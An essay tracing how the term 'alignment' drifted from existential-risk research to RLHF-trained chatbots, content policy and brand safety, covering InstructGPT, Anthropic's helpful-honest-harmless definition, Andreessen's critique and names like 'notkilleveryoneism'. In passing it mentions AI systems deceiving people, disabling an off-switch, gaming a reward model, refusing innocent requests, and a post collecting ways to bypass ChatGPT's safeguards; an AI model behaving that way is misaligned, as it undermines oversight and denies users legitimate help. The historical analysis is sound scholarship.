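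The existing vocabulary fitted this gap well. Russell had warned about machines with objectives that leave out something people care about, and predicting the next word leaves out nearly everything a customer wants from an assistant, so Ouyang and colleagues called that objective "misaligned". The harm was much smaller than in Russell's example of a paper-clip machine that takes resources people need, since a user lost only a few seconds when GPT-3 failed to write about a frog. Krueger notes that engineers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want, whereas he reserves it for getting them to *want* to do what people want. A model that tries to help but lacks the knowledge would therefore count as aligned in his sense but not in theirs.

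### DeepMind applies alignment to systems that only produce text

Most earlier writing on alignment imagined a machine, such as a cleaning robot, that acts in the world on a person's behalf. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, calls this a "delegate agent" and focuses instead on "language agents", which can only produce text. Amodei and colleagues had thought in 2016 that speech systems could do relatively little harm, and Kenton and colleagues set out to challenge this. They also thought language agents were a sensible place to start, because a system that can only write has fewer ways than a robot to take control of its surroundings, and because companies can deploy software faster than machinery.

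"Alignment of Language Agents" (2021) distinguished Christiano's intent alignment from behaviour alignment, which means creating an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". The paper acknowledged that nobody knew how to express an AI's intentions mathematically, and that it was unclear whether existing systems had intentions. Behaviour was easier to observe, which may be one reason so much later work concentrated on it.

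Kenton and colleagues brought offensive language under the heading of alignment by treating training data as part of how designers specify what they want. In their view, misalignment can arise by accident when designers make a mistake in that specification. Text from the web contains prejudice and falsehoods, so a model that learns from it will reproduce them even though its designers never wanted that. A chatbot that produces a slur therefore fails in the same way as a cleaning robot that breaks a vase. The harmful content they listed included discriminatory remarks, instructions for making weapons, tips on avoiding taxes and bad responses to people in distress. When a group of doctors tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered a question about suicide by recommending suicide.

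The paper still covers the older concerns, including systems that deceive people, tamper with the feedback they receive, disable an off-switch or only appear to share their designers' objective. It leaves out malicious use. Kenton and colleagues treated this as an important but separate issue, because the designers may have made no mistake if a person deliberately uses a model to write hate speech. Companies soon began training chatbots to refuse such requests and called this alignment as well.

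### "Helpful, honest, and harmless"

In December 2021 Anthropic, a new AI company whose staff included Amodei and Olah, offered a much shorter definition. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an AI as "aligned" if it was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful AI makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest AI gives accurate information and is as confident as it should be. For example, when it claims to be 80% confident, it is correct 80% of the time. A harmless AI is neither offensive nor discriminatory, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

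"Harmless" thus rules out both insulting someone and helping to build a bomb, a clear case of vertical creep. Askell and colleagues knew the criteria were loose. They wrote that people and cultures disagree about what is harmful, and that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" partly because they are "simple and memorable", and three words fit within the five that Raemon had allowed for a large audience. The paper's appendix defines alignment more carefully, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. An agent whose only desire is to see another's desires satisfied is therefore maximally aligned with it. Askell and colleagues argued that an assistant could hardly *always* be helpful, honest and harmless towards a group of people without being highly aligned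 with them. The argument depends on "always". A company can observe that an assistant is harmless in many conversations, but this is weaker evidence of alignment.

The appendix also considers a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. Askell and colleagues thought it a good candidate and compared it with corrigibility, a machine's readiness to accept correction, which had been one of the three challenges in MIRI's 2014 agenda. But they kept only three words in the definition, so the property closest to the fear of losing control of AI stayed in an appendix that probably few users of the slogan read.

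Askell and colleagues still warned that more powerful systems might produce "truly devastating results", and they said they shared the concern that aligning extremely capable AIs would be a qualitatively different problem. They worked on chatbots because general-purpose systems now existed, so researchers could first try to align those and then study how the methods fared as models grew. If these attempts kept failing, that would be a persuasive argument for more caution about building larger models.

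Askell and colleagues began with the simplest method they could think of, which was to place a 4,600-word text in front of each conversation. It contained 14 fictional exchanges in which an assistant behaved well. None of these showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The text made small models worse at other tasks, such as writing code, but had little or no such effect on large ones. The researchers called such a loss of performance an "alignment tax". Alignment had become something that a company could add to a model and measure, along with any loss of performance it caused.

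### How RLHF works and what it did for InstructGPT

OpenAI was soon selling models that it described in these terms. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published on 27 January 2022, announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default for OpenAI's customers. The company wrote that this was the first time its alignment research "has been applied to our product". The method was RLHF, which Christiano and others had developed on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Christiano also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so the existential-risk community helped to build the technique that gave "alignment" its new meaning.

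Ouyang and colleagues trained the models as follows:

1. Demonstrations. Contractors read a prompt and wrote the answer they thought a good assistant should give. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.
2. Rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers from the models and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs.
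3. Reward model. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the contractors' actual choices become as probable as possible.
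4. Reinforcement learning. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm changed the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person ranked the answers at this stage.

In the last step, the language model can learn to produce answers that score well but that people dislike, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the contractors' preferences. Kenton and colleagues had pointed to a text-summarising system that eventually did this. To guard against it, OpenAI penalised the new model for moving too far from the older one that had imitated the demonstrations. The penalty subtracted 0.02 × log(*p*/*q*) from each score, where *p* is the probability that the new model gives the answer and *q* is the same probability for the older model.

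This procedure counts an answer as good if the contractors would rank it highly, and nothing in it refers to human values as such. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Contractors agreed with each other on which answer was better roughly 73% of the time.

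These people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples to guide it. The comparison may have favoured InstructGPT, because many of the judges had also supplied its training data, but a separate group of contractors who had supplied none had much the same preferences. The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed, which made the method attractive to a company with customers.

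InstructGPT improved less on toxicity and bias. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. It was no less biased on two standard tests, but it made things up about half as often in tasks such as summarising (21% of the time against 41%). The first commercially "aligned" model was mainly better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

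### How company rules entered the ratings

Content moderation entered alignment partly because harm is hard to measure. OpenAI first asked its contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to speculate too much about what somebody might do with the text. It switched to narrower questions, most of them familiar to social network moderators, that the contractors could answer by reading the text. OpenAI now asked whether the answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, encouraged terrorism or self-harm, gave harmful advice, or expressed an opinion or a moral judgment.

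The contractors also had to mark whether an answer was inappropriate for a "customer assistant". Their instructions for the final evaluation told them to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This standard concerns tone as much as harm, since most people would object to a sarcastic reply from a help desk even if it was accurate and harmed nobody.

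OpenAI's own view of sensitive speech also influenced who became a contractor. Its researchers labelled texts by whether they might arouse strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, sexual, violent or political. They then looked for candidates who agreed with their labels at least about 75% of the time. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged a further influence, "the preferences implicit in our API policies", meaning the rules it set for its customers.

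Legal risk is harder to trace. The instructions used "protected class", a term from American discrimination law, and counted promoting illegal activity as harmful, but the excerpts that OpenAI published do not mention the company's own liability. OpenAI's later *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. OpenAI describes training its models "to align to" the document's principles, so in its vocabulary, aligning a model includes making it less likely to cause a lawsuit or a scandal. This comes close to brand safety, the practice of keeping a company's name away from offensive or embarrassing content.

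Refusals came slightly later than the ratings. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. They planned to train it to refuse some requests, but worried that it might then refuse innocent ones too.

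Anthropic put more emphasis on harmlessness in April 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked workers to provoke a model into misbehaving, either by helping with something like a bank robbery or by using toxic language. Their harmlessness training thus treated helping with a crime and using rude words as examples of one problem. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "harmful" meant. Google instead gave raters of its chatbot LaMDA a definition of safety based on its corporate AI Principles. Depending on the company, "aligned" could reflect official policy or the raters' own instincts.

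After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many more people encountered these decisions. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) responded to users who had shared answers they considered politically biased or offensive. By then, the company's guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers included examples and edge cases on political controversy. Some outsiders already saw the method as a filter. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calls InstructGPT's reward model a "censor" model. The term poorly describes a system that mostly rewarded answers for being useful, but it is understandable if refusals are the part of the training that users notice.

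### One crude joke, four standards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a crude joke about a named politician's sex life, to tell at a party. The table compares four standards that people might use to judge whether the chatbot's response is "aligned". The verdicts are inferences from the standards, since none of the papers discusses this case.

| Standard | What it asks | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
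| Value alignment | Does the response fit human values? | Depends on whose values count |
| Intent alignment | Is the chatbot trying to do what its operator wants? | Write the joke, if the user is the operator |
| Content policy | Does the response fall into a forbidden category? | Refuse, if the policy forbids sexual content about real people |
| Brand safety | Could the response embarrass the company? | Refuse, or offer something mild |

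Value alignment gives no clear answer because decent people disagree about the joke. Some think mocking the powerful is healthy, and others think even politicians deserve some privacy. Askell and colleagues had observed that one AI cannot be maximally aligned with two people whose values conflict. OpenAI later gave a reason in *Our approach to the Model Spec* for not settling such questions itself. If its models chose which instructions to obey by the company's "own view of what is good for society", it said, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level.

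Under intent alignment, whether a chatbot is aligned depends on whom it is working for. If it is working for the user, refusing to tell a joke is a failure, but telling a feeble one is not if the chatbot did its best. If a bank has installed the chatbot to answer questions about mortgages, the bank is arguably the operator, and the chatbot should steer the conversation back to mortgages.

A content policy is more mechanical, because nobody has to work out whether a joke would hurt anyone. A joke about the politician's haircut would pass, one about their sex life would not, and one about their religion might break a rule on hate speech. Brand safety depends on who sees the joke. The company has little to fear if the joke stays at the party and much more if a screenshot reaches a newspaper. It also has a reason to treat politicians from rival parties alike, even if a joke about one of them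 would be funnier or better deserved.

InstructGPT's contractors had to apply something like all four standards at once. A contractor would have marked the joke as sexual and probably as inappropriate for a customer assistant. But under the instructions for the final evaluation, sexual content counted against an answer only when the user had not asked for it. Contractors could also prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more harmless one, except in high-stakes matters such as medical advice. They could reasonably have disagreed about whether to rank the joke above a refusal. In training, the reward model would then turn such rankings into a score that does not show whether the contractor was thinking of the user's wishes, public morals or the company's reputation. The four standards probably came to share a name mainly because RLHF treats them all in the same way.

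### The new usage outside the laboratories

Businesses presented alignment as a way to get more from a product. In *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article Scale AI published in November 2022, Andresen (2022) promises to show readers how alignment "can unleash untapped potential in existing models". Scale had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors and had an obvious interest in the subject, since this kind of alignment requires a steady supply of human raters. The sales pitch is about performance and does not mention brand safety. The *Model Spec*'s reference to reputational harm is much better evidence that companies also wanted to avoid embarrassment.

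Among people who used open models, which anyone can download, "alignment" could mean a chatbot's refusals and political leanings. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI* quotes Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who releases models that answer questions ChatGPT would decline. Hartford wrote that ChatGPT seemed to be aligned with American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. He told the reporter, "I do not oppose alignment," but he did not believe there was "one true correct alignment". He wanted each organisation that runs a chatbot to choose its own, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could have different ones.

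That remark would have puzzled a reader of MIRI's 2014 agenda, for whom an aligned superintelligence was one that did not ruin the world. OpenAI's researchers would have understood it, since Ouyang and colleagues had themselves suggested training models that could represent the preferences of different groups. Hartford and OpenAI disagreed about who should decide what a chatbot may say, but they both called the decision "alignment". The investor Marc Andreessen took this usage only slightly further when he equated alignment with censorship.

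The usage was still current in August 2025, when OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their views with its *Model Spec* and changed some of the rules as a result. It called the exercise *Collective alignment* (2025). Here "alignment" means how well a company's rules for its models agree with public opinion, which a survey can measure.

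### The "empty signifier"

By late 2023 some researchers who worked on human feedback thought the word "alignment" had become a problem. Kirk and colleagues compared it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an "empty signifier", a term that can unite people because it has no fixed meaning. The campaign slogan "change" works this way, since everyone can support it and whoever wins decides what it meant. Kirk and colleagues thought that phrases like "aligned with human values" had the same appeal, because hardly anyone would argue for the opposite.

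They argued that such vagueness can last only until somebody has to build a model. To train one, a company must choose which behaviours to reward, write instructions, hire raters and decide what to do when the raters disagree. The universal-sounding goal then comes to reflect the preferences of particular people, often a small number of workers in the United States or the employees of an American company. The word "alignment" can make their preferences look like everyone's. Kirk and colleagues warned that this could become "a form of digital colonialism".

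In a footnote, Kirk and colleagues list what other researchers had taken alignment to mean: matching people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, communication norms, intentions, expectations or goals, or avoiding harm and suffering. The list ends with "even mitigating far-future notions of 'x-risk'", the usual abbreviation for existential risk. Nine years after MIRI adopted the word for work on superintelligence, MIRI's concern had become the outlying interpretation. This is only one footnote, but Kirk and colleagues knew the technical literature well and evidently did not expect their readers to think of extinction first.

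To remedy this, they asked everyone who collects data for alignment to state two choices. The first is whether the raters judge something broad, such as which answer is "better", or specific traits, such as honesty. The second is whether the developer defines these terms in detail or leaves them to the raters. The table shows some of their examples.

| | The developer defines the terms | The raters interpret the terms |
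|---|---|---|
| Broad goal | OpenAI's early work on summaries, which asked for the best summary and explained at length what makes one good | A public website where visitors choose the better of two chatbots' answers |
| Specific traits | OpenAI's 2023 guidelines on political bias, and Google's LaMDA | Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless" |

Kirk and colleagues wanted developers to report which of these combinations they had used, but did not recommend a particular one. The choice affects how to interpret the data. If a developer has defined "harmless" in detail, a disagreement between two raters suggests that one of them misread the guidelines, whereas if the raters were free to interpret the word, the disagreement is information about how people differ. Kirk and colleagues also thought that some terms need no definition, and quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse"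 explains that everyone can see what a horse is. The length of an answer is similarly obvious, but its harmlessness is not.

"Empty" seems too strong for the papers that did most to spread the word. Askell and colleagues defined their three criteria, and Kirk and colleagues praise Ouyang and colleagues for explaining whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT. By 2023 "alignment" had too many meanings, several of them fairly precise. The remedy would still help with the crude joke, because readers would learn whether a rater who marked it down was enforcing a company's rule or expressing a personal dislike. It would help much less with Krueger's distinction between a model that does what people want and one that wants what they want. Raters see only a model's answers, so a developer could report both choices in full and readers still wouldn't know which kind of model it had built.

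## 2022 to 2023: complaints about the drift and the replacement names

### Soares and Christiano warn about "alignment"

People in the existential-risk community had noticed the meaning of "alignment" drifting away from theirs more than a year before Kirk and colleagues put existential risk last in their list of meanings. In October 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res 2022) that he usually told people he cared about "alignment", but that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and he might need a new one soon. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) He was probably alluding to the psychologist Steven Pinker's "euphemism treadmill", in which each polite substitute for an awkward word becomes awkward in turn.

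Most of the post was about "safety", a term Soares liked even less because people took it to mean an AI that is harmless but useless, or a policy of never running any risk. He counted an AGI as safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He set the bar this low because he thought a team that met it with an AGI powerful enough to end the period of danger would have solved most of the problem and could probably reduce the risk much further. He also thought that "safety" hid the goal of the work, which was to use AI to make the long-run future go very well.

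One reader replied that "alignment" was "already broken", since OpenAI had presented InstructGPT as alignment and it seemed to do nothing about existential risk. The reader preferred "safety". It might make people think of self-driving cars, but they would at least be thinking about unintended harm from machines, and extinction is an extreme case of that. The reader thought Soares's talk of good long-term outcomes would make an even worse name, because effective altruists would know what he meant, but other AI researchers would read into it whatever they already wanted, such as a technological utopia or an image classifier that does not mislabel people in racist ways. "What is a name except public messaging?" the reader asked. *Don't call it AI alignment* also preferred "safety", because it saw control as the real issue, but people who shared the fear of extinction did not agree on which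 term was more damaged.

Christiano gave a more specific warning in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He was willing to call ChatGPT misaligned, because it made up facts and often defended them when challenged, which its designers did not want. He thought training it to be honest was useful practice for a time when AI systems would make claims that nobody could check. But he worried about companies using alignment techniques to produce "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems". If people came to see those systems as alignment's great successes, anyone who found them irritating might turn against alignment as a whole.

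Christiano proposed separating the alignment technique from companies' decisions about how to use it. If researchers solve the technical problem, developers can choose whether their chatbots write erotica, and customers and legislators can respond to those choices. As an alignment researcher, he took no side in them. He did want to persuade developers not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he feared that "a vague public conflation between AI alignment and corporate policies" would make that harder. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, accepted the warning about a backlash but disputed the separation.

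Several readers mistook Christiano's title to mean that alignment has nothing to do with the faults of existing systems, and one of them suggested a clearer version. These readers were on a specialist forum, so the general public was unlikely to understand the title any better.

Other comments suggested that the backlash had already begun. One said that many users were angry when Stability AI delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual images, partly because the new version seemed worse at drawing people. It said at least one person bought a machine with four expensive chips to train their own model. Another commenter wrote that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and wondered whether anyone still cared about existential risk. Christiano answered that most people working on alignment cared more about the long-term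 risks than about chatbots' opinions. He added that even in ChatGPT's case, honesty and helpfulness mattered more than political correctness. OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT support this, but few ChatGPT users had read them.

A harder objection was that some hostility to alignment might be justified. A commenter pointed out that if a handful of corporations design all the best AI systems, a technique for getting AI to do what its designer wants gives those corporations more power. Christiano replied that people who fear this should oppose the development of AI, or particular uses of it, and would gain little by hoping for machines that nobody can control. He also thought it hardly possible for an AI to be able to serve the values of all humanity but not those of a smaller group. His reply is sensible, but it implies that a person can understand "alignment" exactly as he did and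 still dislike it.

### Andreessen equates alignment with censorship

In June 2023 the venture capital firm a16z published an essay by its co-founder Marc Andreessen in defence of AI. Andreessen first called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then turned to the fear that AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation. He attributed the term "AI alignment" to people with this second fear, and wrote that it raised the question of whose values they meant.

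Andreessen argued from his experience of the "trust and safety" disputes at social media companies. He accepted that every platform has to restrict something, since almost every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he thought that once a company has any system for removing speech, governments and activists press it to remove more. He expected the same to happen with AI, and thought the stakes were higher because AI was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He told his readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

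Christiano's prediction seems to have partly come true within six months, with a famous investor telling a large audience that alignment was a programme for controlling speech. But Christiano expected people to become frustrated with timid chatbots and blame alignment, whereas Andreessen traced his frustration to a decade of social media moderation and extended it to AI. He also described the people who fear extinction and the people who fear harmful speech as different groups, and rejected each group's views for separate reasons. He would presumably have dismissed a robot uprising as superstition even if chatbots had never been trained to refuse requests. Andreessen's readers are more likely to have conflated the two worries as Christiano feared, and could have come away thinking that an "alignment researcher" was a kind of censor.

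Andreessen asked whose values an aligned system follows. Under Christiano's definition, it simply follows those of whoever designed it. Like Andreessen, Christiano hoped developers would be free to make different choices about what their systems say. Andreessen's complaint was about who makes those choices.

His history of the terms is wrong. By his account, people who feared that AI would kill everyone had called their subject "AI safety", and people worried about social harms had recently replaced this with "AI alignment". "Alignment" had been displacing "safety", but the existential-risk community had made that change itself by 2021. People who worked on bias and misinformation mostly called their field "AI ethics".

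Other accounts from the time used the terms in nearly the opposite way to Andreessen. A month before Andreessen's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, gave a talk on "reform AI alignment". His slides, *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), paired "AI ethics" with the fear of an AI dystopia and "AI alignment" with the fear of a "Paperclipalypse", named after the paper-clip machine. TIME (2023) described alignment as a field that aims to prevent "Terminator-like scenarios". In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) described the popular stereotypes of two hostile camps, calling the one that worries about extinction "Alignment" and the one that worries about social harms "Ethics".

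Outsiders could easily confuse AI safety with AI ethics. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts a November 2022 talk in which Aaronson admitted that until recently he had thought the two terms were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Andreessen was describing a real change in usage, since Anthropic's 2021 definition of alignment covered offensive and discriminatory speech, but he mistook this newer use for the whole meaning and credited it to the wrong people. He correctly reported the latest development, a proposal to rename the original worry "AI notkilleveryoneism", which he described as not yet widely adopted "but at least clear".

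### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

legost.in's dictionary entry *AI notkilleveryoneism*, which draws on Wiktionary, credits the word to Yudkowsky and dates it to 2023, but it was already in use in 2022. The earliest dated use seems to be in *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a LessWrong post written on 5 December 2022, which the AI Incident Database also lists under that year. The post collects tricks for getting ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car. Its writer was surprised that the chatbot could pretend to be a computer's command line and remember the files in it, and wrote that this might have "AI notkilleveryoneism implications".

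The writer did not explain the word, so some LessWrong readers had probably seen it before. Yudkowsky may well have coined it, perhaps slightly earlier than the dictionary indicates. A forum commenter later said he was leading a campaign to replace "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with it, and Christiano called it a "recent amusing proposal" in a discussion that mentions his December post. Neither comment establishes who used it first.

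The name "notkilleveryoneism" was meant to resist the drift that had affected its predecessors. Listeners can replace the intended meanings of "friendly", "safe" and "aligned" with pleasant everyday ones, but "notkilleveryoneism" has no everyday meaning. A company can advertise a chatbot as aligned because it declines to tell crude jokes, but it could hardly claim progress in notkilleveryoneism on the same evidence. The name also fits within Raemon's five-word limit.

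The early users of "Don't-Kill-Everyoneism", a name with several spellings, were mostly people who already feared that AI could kill everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used it in *AI #1*, the first issue of the weekly newsletter he began in February 2023, for the desire that AI should "not kill all people and not wipe out all value in the universe". The newsletter had a regular section for what he considered bad arguments on the subject, and two weeks later, in *AI #3*, he hoped that he had covered most of the classic ones. Mowshowitz thought that racist AI systems were a "very real" problem, but complained that people concerned with it were "hijacking" the term "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers, in turn, felt that talk of extinction had hijacked the public conversation. They also criticise people who reserve "safety" for extinction, because someone wrongly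 accused by a biased police system has reason to feel unsafe.

MIRI used the new name in a technical post on 21 March 2023 but wrote it as "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)", apparently because even readers of its website might not recognise the new name alone. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (Worley, 2023), a short post published on 10 May, welcomed a change in public debate. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter in March calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky had replied that six months was far too short. Worley thought that people could now speak openly about the danger, though it still felt odd to mention stakes higher than "merely killing all humans".

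That March, Yudkowsky kept the word "safety" in a magazine article for general readers and explained it as "not killing literally everyone", so readers got the new name's meaning without having to learn the name. The researcher Bushnaq later called himself an "AI notkilleveryoneism researcher", but in the next sentence he used "AIS", short for AI safety, for the whole field. The name spread far enough that a dictionary recorded it and Andreessen mocked its users' frustration, but even its supporters kept using the words it was meant to replace.

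The dictionary already defines the word slightly more loosely, as AI safety that aims to prevent "harms such as literal human extinction". The words "such as" allow for other harms.

### Objections to the joke

One objection was that "everyone" is too strong. In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter estimated a less than 50% chance that AI systems would kill literally all humans even if they took over the world, but considered a billion or more deaths a substantial possibility. An AI might spare people out of slight kindness, much as humans would probably not exterminate every alien they met, or because it had something to gain, for example through some form of trade. On this view, the central danger is that humanity loses control of its future, and everyone dying is one way that could happen.

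As a comparison, the commenter imagined someone who said they worked on "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". A listener would ask whether they expected Putin to kill every American. If they answered that they mainly feared he would gain more power and start a terrible war, the listener would think the name misleading. The commenter also suspected that Soares and Yudkowsky found it convenient to speak of AI killing "literally everyone", because when pressed they allowed that an AI might store people's minds and revive them later. The original poster partly accepted the criticism and promised to be careful about treating the risks of takeover and extinction as one number.

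The objection matters because the name's whole appeal was that it was literally accurate. If its users have to qualify it, it has the same problem as "Friendly AI". It also excludes some outcomes that its users feared at least as much as extinction, such as people surviving under a permanent tyranny run by machines. Mowshowitz seems to have noticed this, since he added the loss of "all value in the universe" to his explanation. However, most people who learned the word would have understood roughly the scale of disaster its users meant, which "alignment" no longer conveyed by 2023.

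The other complaint, a practical one, was that the movement no longer had a name other people could use. The commenter who described Yudkowsky's campaign blamed the campaign for this, and said that a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on politics needs such a name. People who wrote "AI safety" were now likely to be told that it meant a different group with a different programme, and that "doomers" was rude. Given those options, the commenter preferred the rude one. A better name might not last, since newcomers with other concerns could adopt it as they had adopted "AI safety".

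When someone asked who this different group was supposed to be, the commenter quoted Yudkowsky as saying that "AI safety" now meant publishable, fundable topics that appealed to the academic left. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky was wrong, because people usually called those topics "AI ethics". If this participant was right, the campaign had given up a name that still largely belonged to the movement.

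"Notkilleveryoneism" was also awkward to use. An engineer can align a model, measure how aligned it is and work on an alignment team, but "notkilleveryoneism" has no verb and no convenient adjective. A civil servant would probably hesitate to put it in the title of a report. It worked best among people who enjoyed the joke, who were also the least likely to misunderstand "alignment".

### Other replacement names

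People who disliked both the old names and the joke had several alternatives. These differed in what they left out, as the table shows.

| Name | What it covers | What it leaves out | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Stopping AI from killing everyone | Present-day harms and, taken literally, takeovers that leave survivors | Stayed mostly in forums and newsletters |
| AI existential safety | Preventing existential catastrophe, by technical or other means | Harms from which humanity could recover | Specialists use it, but others easily shorten it to "AI safety" |
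| Superalignment | Getting AI much smarter than people to follow human intent | Present-day harms, misuse and the choice of good goals | OpenAI named a team after it in 2023 and disbanded the team in 2024 |
| Aimability | Getting AI to do what its maker or user intends, good or bad | The choice of good goals | Little use outside the forums |
| Goalcraft | Choosing goals for AI that lead to the best outcomes | Getting a machine to pursue them | Little use outside the forums |

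"AI existential safety" was the most precise of the serious names, and Christiano recommended it for work on reducing existential risk. Its supporters liked that it names a problem without assuming a solution. Calling the whole community "alignment" suggests that aligning AI systems is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, although treaties or limits on computing power might also help. The weakness of "AI existential safety" is that a listener who drops the unfamiliar word "existential" is left with "AI safety" and thinks of self-driving cars again. Rob Bensinger of MIRI was also concerned that many people hear "existential risk" as "extinction risk" and forget futures in which humanity survives but achieves far less than it could have. He still preferred the term to plain "safety".

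The term "superalignment" came from OpenAI, which set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The prefix restored the meaning that MIRI had given "alignment" in 2014. The word alone no longer implied superintelligence, at least at OpenAI, which had applied it to its products. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, though some researchers elsewhere continued to use the term.

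The terms "aimability" and "goalcraft" addressed a different confusion. The forum writer who proposed them had asked people on Twitter what "alignment" meant, and the answers split fairly evenly between getting an AI to pursue whatever goal its maker chooses (aimability) and giving it a good goal (goalcraft). The writer compared using one word for both to putting the engineers who design car engines and the programmers who design satellite navigation into one field called "Gud Car Studies". The writer thought that almost all technical work was on aimability, and that hardly anyone would work on goalcraft because nobody had a word for it. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" was the leading example of what work on goalcraft could look like.

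This pair of names would have helped with Andreessen's question, "Whose values?", because it is a question about goalcraft, which a researcher who works on aimability can reasonably decline to answer. But neither name refers to extinction, and "aimability" would have covered the same commercial work as "alignment" did, since a chatbot that follows its company's content policy is a success of aimability. The proposal restored a distinction that Christiano had drawn in 2018, but it did nothing for people who wanted the association with disaster back.

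*Why “AI alignment” would better be renamed into “Artificial Intention research”* proposed another name. One reader replied that alignment was only one part of AI safety research, alongside interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and that the new name would suit the larger field better. The participants first had to settle what the existing name referred to, which may be one reason so few of these proposals were adopted.

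Some people doubted that any name could keep its meaning. In a discussion of "AI existential safety", one commenter predicted that people would stretch "catastrophic risk" to cover accidents that kill dozens, and thought that "existential risk" was safer but could also be stretched. The commenter advised making the idea of catastrophe mainstream first and expecting any popular word for it to weaken for a while. This is close to Fowler's account of semantic diffusion. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* describes a later case, in which people had apparently begun to apply "loss of control" to existing systems, in the way a driver might lose control of a car and then recover. Its writer was unsure how common this was and was willing to give up the phrase.

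### Did "alignment" have an original meaning?

All these complaints assume that "alignment" used to mean something more definite, which Christiano denied. When someone on a forum wrote that the goal of alignment was for AI not to kill everyone, he replied that "there was no time when alignment meant" that. He argued that the early definitions were all broader, and so was Bostrom's control problem. He also cared a great deal about preventing extinction, but he considered it a special case.

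Christiano was harshest about Yudkowsky's appeal to good outcomes, which he called "an absolutely terrible definition". It would even count AI ethics work as alignment if it makes future systems turn out better, as well as work on spreading the benefits of AI more fairly. Christiano wrote that people who define the word this way "cannot complain about linguistic drift when 'alignment' means anything at all".

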